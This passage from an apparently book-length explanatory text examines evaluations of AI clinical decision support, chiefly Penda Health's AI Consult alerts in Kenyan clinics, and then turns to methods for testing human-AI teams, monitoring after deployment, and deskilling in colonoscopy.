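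Penda had already tried simpler software. From 2019, its electronic record included decision trees that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year, alongside other efforts to improve quality, adherence to guidelines rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent. But the decision trees covered few conditions, and many weaknesses in history taking and diagnosis remained. In February 2024, Penda added AI Consult, which sends the notes from a visit, without the patient's name, to a large language model and displays the model's comments.

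### A button that clinicians had to press

The first version of AI Consult worked only on request. The clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose a type of feedback and read the reply. Korom and colleagues put its use at about 60 percent of visits. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report lower figures from the system logs for the first eight months, when use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits and averaged 21.7 percent. The 60 percent may describe later months or the clinics that used it most.

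Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed clinicians and other staff. Some clinicians consulted the tool only when a case seemed complex and skipped it when they felt sure of themselves, so they would also skip it when they were confident but wrong.

Staff also complained about advice that did not fit the clinics. The model sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or tests that the clinics rarely did, and it mistook a local brand of cough syrup for an antibiotic. Its advice on fluids for dehydration differed slightly from the national protocol. Slow internet connections delayed the replies.

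A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had requested the most detailed feedback (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). The panel found that 99 percent of the replies fitted local guidelines, but some contained errors that a local colleague would not make. The model expanded "FGC", the clinicians' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95 percent as abnormal, although that reading is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

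In 62 percent of these visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. Yet when clinicians rated the tool's replies during its first eight months, 99.5 percent of the ratings were positive. Positive ratings were therefore a poor guide to whether the tool affected clinicians' decisions.

The panel judged that 115 replies, or 7.8 percent, contained potentially harmful advice. Penda's earlier audit of 100 cases had found none. If the true rate had been 7.8 percent in both samples, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

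Of the 115 harmful replies, 67 (58 percent) were at least partly reflected in the final notes. Where records already contained a risk before clinicians consulted the tool, they reduced or removed it in only 22 percent. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice, but the two percentages measure different things. If a clinician has already chosen the wrong drug and the model endorses it, the harmful advice appears in the final notes without the clinician changing anything, whereas removing a risk requires the clinician to change a decision. An audit of the cases with major safety concerns found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the notes. The comparison is still worrying, because a second opinion that confirms errors gives false reassurance.

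### Running in the background

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version that checks every visit without waiting for a request. It runs at five stages: the vital signs and main complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, and the treatment plan. At each stage, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

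The designers first had to decide when the software should run. They considered checking the notes only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. In tests, this was too late, because the clinician had usually already explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change that advice. Checking too early would produce comments on unfinished notes. Penda chose to run the check when the clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves to another part of the record.

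That rule created a loop of pop-ups. If a red alert about the vital signs appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, they had to leave the notes field to acknowledge it. The software took this to mean the notes were complete and sent them to the model, which flagged them as inadequate with another red alert. Engineers broke the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a new check.

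The first design had only red pop-ups, so it could not raise less serious problems without interrupting clinicians. Penda added the yellow bell for these problems. It also added the green tick, because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming. The tick showed them that the check had finished and they could carry on.

Another fault, slow replies, appeared only in daily use. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that advice arrived too late because many clinics were now sending requests at once. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. Penda also chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly for speed. Penda judged that models that reason at length before answering would give better advice on difficult cases, but often after the clinician had made the decision.

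To adapt the advice to the clinics, Penda put summaries of clinical guidelines, its own procedures and examples of each colour into the model's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), early feedback revealed further mismatches, such as alerts when a child's record lacked a blood pressure reading, which Penda does not routinely take. Penda stopped the tool from asking for such information and for tests its clinics could not do. It also relaxed the standard for patient histories. Although the model's requests were reasonable, meeting them would have required too large a change in how clinicians took notes. Missing vital signs continued to trigger a red alert. Penda set these thresholds with wording and examples rather than numerical scores.

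Some problems remained. One clinician reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient vomited everything and could not keep tablets down. Another said the tool kept changing its recommended approach. This may happen because the tool checks the notes repeatedly, and each check is a new request based on different text.

Penda also had to change how some clinicians worked. Those who wrote their notes after the consultation received advice so late that the patient might already have collected the medicine. Coaches taught them to write during the visit and wait for the check before taking the next step. Joint optimisation, the idea from the coal mines, allows changes to both the technology and the way people work, but this change put part of the burden of the tool's timing on the clinicians.

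### Why the alerts changed little at first

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran the tool in shadow mode, recording alerts without displaying them. Managers tracked one main measure, the "left in red" rate. A visit counted as left in red if the last check at any stage was still red when the visit ended. If a clinician corrected the problem, the next check normally returned yellow or green.

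At the start of February 2025, between 35 and 40 percent of visits in each group ended with a red alert. Without shadow mode, Penda could not have compared the groups. It would have known that more than 60 percent of visits ended without a red alert, and might have credited the tool for decisions that clinicians would have made anyway.

Penda's reviewers found that the red alerts were generally sound, so they focused on how clinicians used them. From March, experienced colleagues in each clinic coached clinicians weekly as peer champions. In training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which a clinician had improved a patient's care by acting on a red alert. Managers sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and told them which tenth of their peers they fell in. Many were surprised by how they compared. The left-in-red rate then fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the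 tool, while it stayed at about 40 percent in the other group.

These measures gave clinicians information that the alerts did not. A clinician who dismisses a pop-up may never learn whether the warning was right. A colleague's example can show that such a warning was worth heeding, and a clinician's own figure can show a habit of dismissing warnings.

However, engineers also made the tool faster and more consistent during February, and clinicians had more time to get used to it. Early that month, the tool did not display red alerts reliably. The study had no group that received the repaired tool without coaching, so it cannot separate the effect of coaching from the effects of these other changes.

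The improvement was also uneven, and feedback helped least with the clinicians who ignored the most alerts. The rate for clinicians near the best tenth fell from 20 percent to zero. Near the worst tenth, it improved at first and then slipped back. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally lost interest.

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the first check at any stage was red fell from 45 to 35 percent, but stayed between 45 and 50 percent in shadow mode. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning. The clinicians may have learned better medicine or which details the software checks for in the notes, and either would reduce the number of alerts.

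Shadow mode raises an ethical problem if the hidden alerts are good. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The software had recorded several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. Penda could not have known whether showing such alerts would help, which is why it ran the comparison. Before a similar test, a team can decide whether someone should watch the hidden alerts for signs of immediate danger, even if intervening makes the comparison less reliable.

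### What the left-in-red rate rewards

A clinician can lower their left-in-red rate by correcting mistakes or by giving in to wrong alerts, and a justified refusal counts as a failure. Comparing the final colours with independent physicians' ratings can show how much this matters. The physicians rated a sample of the records for clinically meaningful errors without seeing the alerts.

| Final colour at that stage | Errors in history | Errors in tests | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment |
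|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Errors in history, diagnosis and treatment were much more common in red records than in green ones, though the physicians found no meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. For choices of tests, the error rate did not detectably differ between red and green, but clinicians who left those choices in red still received a worse ranking.

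The table also shows that a third of the treatments that ended with a green tick had a meaningful error in the physicians' view. Clinicians who treat the tick as approval, rather than as a sign that the check has finished, will miss many problems.

Korom and colleagues did not test whether the rankings pushed clinicians into accepting wrong alerts. Penda's safety reports contain no case in which the advice caused harm, but staff file these reports only when they notice a problem. Penda told clinicians that the final decision was theirs, so the incentive conflicts with Cherns's principle that an organisation should reward the behaviour it says it wants. It would be safer to use the rate to choose records for review, and to coach a clinician only after a colleague has confirmed that the alerts were right. Clinicians could also record a reason for leaving an alert in red, and a reviewer could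 credit them for good reasons.

### Fewer errors in the records

The rollout was also a study of the tool's effect on care. The study's headline total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. OpenAI gives 20,859 visits for the group with the tool and the paper gives 20,589, so someone probably transposed two digits. The difference is too small to affect the results.

The researchers asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians saw the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, but did not know which clinicians had the tool or what the study was about. In the main period, from 1 March to 18 April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 32 percent fewer errors in history taking, 10 percent fewer in choosing tests, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment.

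These are relative reductions from a high starting point. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13 percent reduction, this implies that the share of visits in which the physicians found a treatment error fell from about 57 to 49 percent. The share with a diagnostic error fell from about 35 to 29 percent.

In February, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4.3 percent lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. This is consistent with coaching and repairs having mattered, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that they did. The reduction in errors involving tests was slightly larger in February than afterwards.

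Two strengths of the study are that clinicians were chosen at random and that the physicians rating the treatments did not know which group each came from. A weakness is that the physicians often disagreed. Two physicians rating the same treatment gave scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale 67 percent of the time. Their agreement on whether a treatment contained an error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such random disagreement makes a difference between the groups harder to detect but would not by itself create one.

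A more serious problem is that the physicians judged records, and the tool was designed to improve records. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but now also wrote down the answer, the physicians would mistake better documentation for better care. When OpenAI's models rated the same kinds of records, the reductions in treatment errors were larger, at 19 to 22 percent. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had already assessed the notes during the visit, so the physicians' lower figures are more credible.

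OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several of its employees co-wrote the paper. This involvement made an independent trial more important, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

Patients did not report a clear benefit either. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those treated with the tool and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the call. Patients' later behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9 percent compared with 12.3 percent), perhaps because they had hoped to leave with medicine.

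Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. For a clinician with 20 patients in a shift, that would add more than an hour. Most of the extra time came from visits with many checks, in which clinicians were revising their notes and decisions.

### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

An independent trial followed almost at once, running in all 16 clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the study. Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda.

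The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). The odds of failure, which are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, were 102 / 4,591 with the tool and 94 / 4,560 without it. The crude odds ratio was therefore 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. The 95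 percent confidence interval for the adjusted ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a small increase.

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The researchers randomised clinical officers, not patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

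| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failure is common | 27 of 900 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, where failure is rare | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse in the total, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure mainly compares like with like, so it is the better guide in the trial too. But it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures, and is not precise enough to establish a benefit. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

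The records again improved when clinicians had the tool. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits gave better ratings to the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this finding accurately but omits that the main outcome showed no significant difference.

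The trial's summary calls the tool safe, a stronger claim than the data support. None of the 6 deaths or 27 hospital admissions appeared to result from the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms, as Agweyu and colleagues point out.

### A thousand red alerts

The trial also examined what clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts. The reviewing physicians judged 49.4 percent of them definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4 percent mostly so, for a total of 91.8 percent. They judged 4.0 percent neutral and 4.2 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

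Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5 percent of cases, partly followed it in 57.3 percent, and did not follow it in 23.2 percent. The physicians considered 71.6 percent of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

Clinicians refused the advice outright 232 times. Even if every refusal was unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed the advice fully or in part. The typical problem was therefore probably that clinicians acted on only part of the advice. For example, a clinician might add the missing diagnosis but leave the unnecessary antibiotic in place. A yes-or-no record of overrides would not show this, so designers should measure which parts of a recommendation people act on. They could also divide a long recommendation into separate actions, so that clinicians can deliberately accept one and reject another.

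An alert can give safe and appropriate advice about a treatment that was already acceptable. The 91.8 percent can therefore be consistent with the 2025 study, in which physicians found no meaningful error in nearly a third of the treatments left in red. Such advice does no harm if the clinician follows it, but it does not justify a compulsory pop-up. The physicians in the trial also judged the clinicians' responses mainly from the records, so a clinician who left out a recommended test because the patient could not pay for it, and did not write that down, may have looked careless.

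The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so its results may be closer to what an ordinary clinic could expect than those of the 2025 study, which used weekly coaching and rankings. But the reviewers examined only red alerts, so their figures don't cover problems in cases that received green ticks.

### Why better records may not have helped patients measurably

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 20 to 10 per 1,000 patients. The 2025 results give no reason to expect such a large effect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13 percent of those errors, whether dangerous or harmless, failures would fall by fewer than 3 per 1,000. The effect could be larger if the tool's red alerts mainly prevented dangerous errors. Later calculations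 suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

Many errors also do no visible harm within two weeks. Physicians in the 2025 study found errors in about half of treatments, but only about 2 percent of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many infections clear despite a poor prescription. Untreated high blood pressure may do its damage years later, and an unnecessary antibiotic may mainly harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria. A tool could improve such decisions without changing the trial's main outcome.

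The notes may also have improved more than the care. The trial found no significant difference in antibiotic prescribing for fever, treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure or diagnosis of malnutrition. These measures depend less on how well a clinician writes, but they involved few patients, so the trial could have missed moderate improvements. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, which suggests that prescribing did change. That saving was more than the 4 cents the model cost, but it does not account for the cost of building and maintaining the software, and it could reflect cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer.

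Finally, the two groups may have been too similar. The clinical officers worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so unless the new groups matched the old ones, some officers in the comparison group had recently spent weeks with the tool and its coaches. Penda's regular audits and training had probably already raised the standard of care. The trial could therefore have understated any benefit, but none of this is evidence that patients benefited.

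## Testing people and system together, before and after launch

Some faults in Penda's adviser, such as the loop of pop-ups, appeared only when clinicians used it, so no test of the language model alone could have found them. Designers can find many such faults before launch by testing the system with its operators. They also have to keep measuring after launch, because after six months operators may use the advice differently and their skills may have changed.

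### A test before launch

The test compares the operator alone, the system alone and the two together. The result for the operator alone is needed to judge whether the system helps, and the result for the system alone to judge whether the operator adds anything. A hospital could test prescribing software in five steps:

1. Collect past cases, ask independent experts to settle the right answer to each, and run the software on all of them to find out where its advice is wrong.
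2. Choose a set of cases in which a known share of the advice is wrong. Use mistakes the software really made, including problems it did not flag, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot.
3. Decide at random which cases each doctor handles alone and which with the software.
4. Give the doctors the same time and interruptions as in an ordinary clinic. If they may ignore the advice at work, let them ignore it in the test.
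5. Report the results separately for right and wrong advice.

If the test set contains more wrong advice than doctors would see in the clinic, the team can correct the average by weighting the results for right and wrong advice according to how often each occurs there. But weighting can't correct for changes in the doctors' behaviour. If half the advice in the test were wrong, doctors would soon learn to distrust the software and would no longer act as they do at work. It is better to keep the share of wrong advice realistic and recruit more doctors. If 60 doctors each handle 40 cases with the software, and the advice is wrong in 4 of the 40, the test yields 240 decisions on wrong advice. Those four cases should differ from doctor to doctor, or the result will depend on the peculiarities of four patients.

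Tests should include time pressure because it can change how people use advice, as it did for the pathology experts who relied more on the AI's estimates during a countdown.

### How a good average can hide harm

Suppose a test of this kind produces 1,000 decisions under each condition, and the software's advice is right 90 percent of the time. The figures below are invented.

| Correct decisions | Doctor alone | Software alone | Doctor with software |
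|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cases with right advice | 720 (80%) | 900 (100%) | 846 (94%) |
| 100 cases with wrong advice | 85 (85%) | 0 (0%) | 40 (40%) |
| All 1,000 cases | 805 (80.5%) | 900 (90%) | 886 (88.6%) |

The average rises by 8 percentage points, but in the cases where the software gives wrong advice, doctors make 60 errors with it and only 15 without it. These are mostly cases that are easy for doctors but hard for the software.

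Whether the hospital should accept this depends on how much harm each error does. The software adds 126 correct decisions where its advice is right and removes 45 where its advice is wrong. Patients are worse off if the new errors are, on average, more than 2.8 times as harmful as the errors the software prevents. That could easily happen if the software mostly prevents needless changes of antibiotic but sometimes leads a doctor to miss a dangerous interaction.

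The result also depends on where the hospital uses the software. Right advice raises accuracy by 14 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 45, so average accuracy improves only if less than 24 percent of the advice is wrong (14 / (14 + 45)). In a clinic where 30 percent of alerts are based on an out-of-date medication list, the software would lower average accuracy unless the doctors learned to be more sceptical. The doctor with the software is also slightly less accurate than the software alone, a pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found across many experiments.

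### Nurses and misleading predictions

An experiment with nurses produced a similar pattern. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested software that predicts which patients will soon need emergency care. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten historical intensive care cases. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also had no AI help, a percentage prediction of an emergency, AI annotations marking the relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

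Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They performed well if they rated real emergencies high and other patients low. The researchers' own account, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), reports that nurses performed 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

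The percentages are relative to how well nurses distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI, so a fall can exceed 100 percent. If nurses normally rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases, a fall of 100 percent would mean they rated both the same, and a fall of 120 percent would mean they rated emergencies 0.6 points lower.

The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. Nurses misclassified those cases when they came with a misleading prediction, so the two did not make up for each other's weaknesses, though in principle they could have. Annotations did not prevent this, even when they marked data that contradicted the prediction. Michael Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Annotations shown without a prediction had good and bad effects similar to those of predictions,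 but weaker.

The two extreme figures do not describe an average patient. A hospital would need to know how often the software makes predictions as misleading as the worst ones in the test, which an experiment with ten selected cases cannot measure. Nurses on a real ward could also go to the bedside or ask a colleague. The study included only 12 licensed nurses, so it is weak evidence about whether experience protects people from wrong advice. Experience did protect the physicians who resisted fluent explanations of such advice.

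Morey and colleagues derive two minimum requirements for testing AI in safety-critical work. Testers should measure how people and AI perform together, and include difficult cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. In AI Frontiers they add that developers should not rely on patching each failure they find, since every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can introduce new ones. They prefer to help operators recognise and recover from failures. Some faults are still worth fixing, such as the one in the collision avoidance device's reversal logic, but the team should then repeat the test.

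Such tests are slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, but they need not be as large as this one. Most of the group's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants.

### What healthcare studies leave out

Few published studies meet these requirements. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies from January 2015 to October 2025, of which 86 compared people's performance with and without AI. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, 36 also reported how the AI performed alone.

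Studies measured patient outcomes even less often. Most diagnostic studies measured accuracy or something close to it. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, where one would most expect researchers to follow patients, only four judged the system by patients' clinical outcomes. Another gap is the work that advice creates, such as checking outputs, settling disagreements and recording reasons, which simple measures of speed can miss.

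In 57 of the studies, researchers measured trust, usually by asking people how much they trusted the system. In 17 they looked at behaviour, such as how often people overrode the advice. Only six studies included a measure of whether trust matched the AI's correctness. Those six come closest to separating acceptance of right advice from acceptance of wrong advice.

About 86 percent of the 140 studies reported positive results, but that figure combines accuracy, speed and users' approval, and approval poorly predicted what clinicians did at Penda. Strong and colleagues did not assess the studies' risk of bias or the effect of journals preferring positive findings, and they warn against reading the percentage as a measure of clinical benefit. They also found little research on loss of skill, but they did not count it as a separate outcome, so they cannot say exactly how many studies measured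 it.

### Results in the first week and the sixth month

Most tests also treat a doctor's first day with a system the same as their hundredth. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) searched for randomised trials of advisory algorithms and found that only 51 of 274 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They define four effects that a trial could measure.

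| Doctors in month six | Good decisions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Have never had the system | 80% | – |
| Receive it for the first time | 88% | Immediate effect: 88 − 80 = +8 |
| Have used it for six months | 82% | Habituation effect: 82 − 88 = −6 |
| Have used it for six months and now lose it | 77% | Skilling effect: 77 − 80 = −3 |

The global effect, meaning the effect of giving everyone in a hospital the system permanently, is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example it is only 2 points, although a test in the first week would have measured 8. The fall might come from alert fatigue or from growing automation bias, which a designer would fix in different ways.

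A common trial design randomises each case, so the same doctor sees the advice in some cases but not in others. With the figures above, a trial in month six would compare 82 percent with roughly 77 percent and show a benefit of 5 points. Part of that benefit exists only because the doctors have become worse at working without the system.

To avoid this error, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases. Some have the system throughout, some never have it, some start on staggered dates and others stop on staggered dates. Researchers can then estimate all four effects, but less precisely, because the available staff are split into so many groups. A clinic with 12 doctors would have to join other clinics to run such a trial. The method also depends on the algorithm staying the same and on doctors not being influenced by colleagues in other groups. The second condition is doubtful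 where doctors share a corridor, as they did at Penda.

### An adviser that doctors stopped opening

People can also stop using a system. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, an adviser built on several large language models. The trial ran for four weeks in a large hospital's emergency department and covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no harmful events.

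Over the four weeks, use of the tool fell from 68 to 30 percent. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28 percent with every additional hour on duty. If 68 percent of doctors opened it at the start of a shift and the odds fell at that rate throughout, 36 percent would open it after four hours and 13 percent after eight.

Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about 9 minutes faster in the unit with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance. Many doctors did not read the advice, so neither result shows what it would achieve if they did.

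Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible for the fall within shifts, but the department may also have become busier or the cases simpler as a shift went on. Tiredness late in a shift does not explain why use fell from week to week, unless the shifts became longer. Some doctors may have concluded that they learned little from the tool. The odds that doctors used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have chosen the cases where they expected it to help.

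Designers need to know the cause because the remedy depends on it. Tired doctors may need advice that appears without a click, but automatic display would only annoy doctors who find the advice obvious.

### What to monitor after launch

A hospital should therefore record use by hour, ward and type of case, because a monthly average would have hidden the fall within shifts. Normal use already produces much of this data. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides and time on task as examples.

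Acceptance is harder to monitor because someone has to judge whether the advice was right. Suppose doctors accept 700 of 1,000 alerts in a month and reject 300. A reviewer examines 50 alerts from each group without knowing what the doctor did, and finds that 46 of the accepted alerts and 20 of the rejected ones were right.

| Estimate for all 1,000 alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|
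| Accepted | 644 | 56 |
| Rejected | 120 | 180 |
| Share accepted | 84% | 24% |

A hundred reviews are enough to roughly estimate both acceptance rates, neither of which could have been worked out from the 30 percent override rate. The reviewer should also look at some cases without an alert, because doctors may be taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

If a doctor changes a prescription after an alert warns of muscle damage, and the patient stays well, the alert may look like a false alarm to a reviewer even if it prevented the harm. Once predictions influence treatment, a hospital generally needs a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without them. One way to get such a group is to introduce the software ward by ward, in random order.

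Workarounds rarely appear in an override count. Doctors might dismiss a pop-up in under a second, choose the first reason on the list every time, or add a phrase to their notes because it turns the alert green. Very short response times and identical reasons in the logs are clues, but a designer usually has to watch people work and ask why they use a workaround, which may be a sensible response to a bad design.

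The hospital also needs to know when the system or the work changes. A supplier may update the model, a new guideline may make old advice wrong, or a clinic may start treating older patients. An update can improve average accuracy and still do harm if the new mistakes occur where users have learned to trust the system. After each update, the team should rerun a fixed set of test cases. If the pattern of mistakes has changed, the team should test the system with users again.

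A small clinic cannot measure everything. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, suggests measuring the risks that matter most in its setting and writing down the rest as assumptions. This at least makes clear which risks nobody has checked.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating a process can make the work left to people harder. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where a machine controls the process and a person watches it. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the machine fails.

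Taking over from automation requires skill, and skills fade without practice. An operator who has only watched for years may be a beginner again when they have to take over, and they will probably be taking over because something unusual has happened. Operators also need time to work out what state the plant is in. The first operators of an automated plant could draw on years of manual work, but their successors would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

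Advisory automation avoids some of this. A doctor who decides on every prescription still sees patients and weighs options, so is not out of practice when the software fails. But a doctor who always reads a suggested diagnosis first may get practice in judging suggestions and less in thinking of diagnoses. Software that critiques a decision only after the doctor has made it should harm the doctor's skills less, because the doctor still does the whole task.

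Bainbridge also questioned how people can monitor a system that designers introduced because it is better than people. An accurate system also gives its users little practice in catching errors. A doctor who receives 20 pieces of advice a week from a system that is right 99 percent of the time will get wrong advice about once every five weeks, and may not notice it.

### Colonoscopy with and without the aid

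Few studies have measured people's skill after they have worked with an automated adviser, and some of those studies are of colonoscopy. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A detection aid marks suspicious areas on the video, and the doctor decides what to do about each mark.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without the aid in the three months before and the three months after it came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89).

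That would be a large loss of skill in three months. However, the study was observational and had no comparison group that never received the aid. The patients examined without it may have differed in the later period, or detection may have fallen for seasonal or other unrelated reasons.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a detection aid, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

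| | Before | With the aid | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the less experienced group while they had it. Their rate after it was removed looks higher than at the start, but three of the seven did very few examinations in that phase, and those three had some of the lowest rates. When the analysis adjusted for who did the examinations, the odds ratio was 1.03, so there was no sign of lasting learning or loss.

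For the experienced group, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This overlaps with the Polish interval, so the Norwegian results are compatible with a moderate loss as well as with none. The studies also measured different situations. The Polish endoscopists worked without the aid on some patients while still using it for others. The Norwegians had lost it altogether and did up to several hundred examinations without it, so a brief decline could have disappeared in the average. Because the aid did not improve the experienced Norwegians' results, they may never have come to depend on it.

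Users may also learn from the advice. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with a detection aid later scored better on colonoscopy quality measures than doctors trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could explain much of the result. Penda's clinicians also triggered fewer red alerts over time, though perhaps partly because they had learned what the software checks for.

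An aid gives immediate feedback when it marks a polyp the trainee has missed, but it may take away practice at finding polyps if it marks them before the trainee has looked. Existing studies do not separate these effects, but designers could do so by delaying the marks for some trainees.

### Practice, training and conditions for withdrawal

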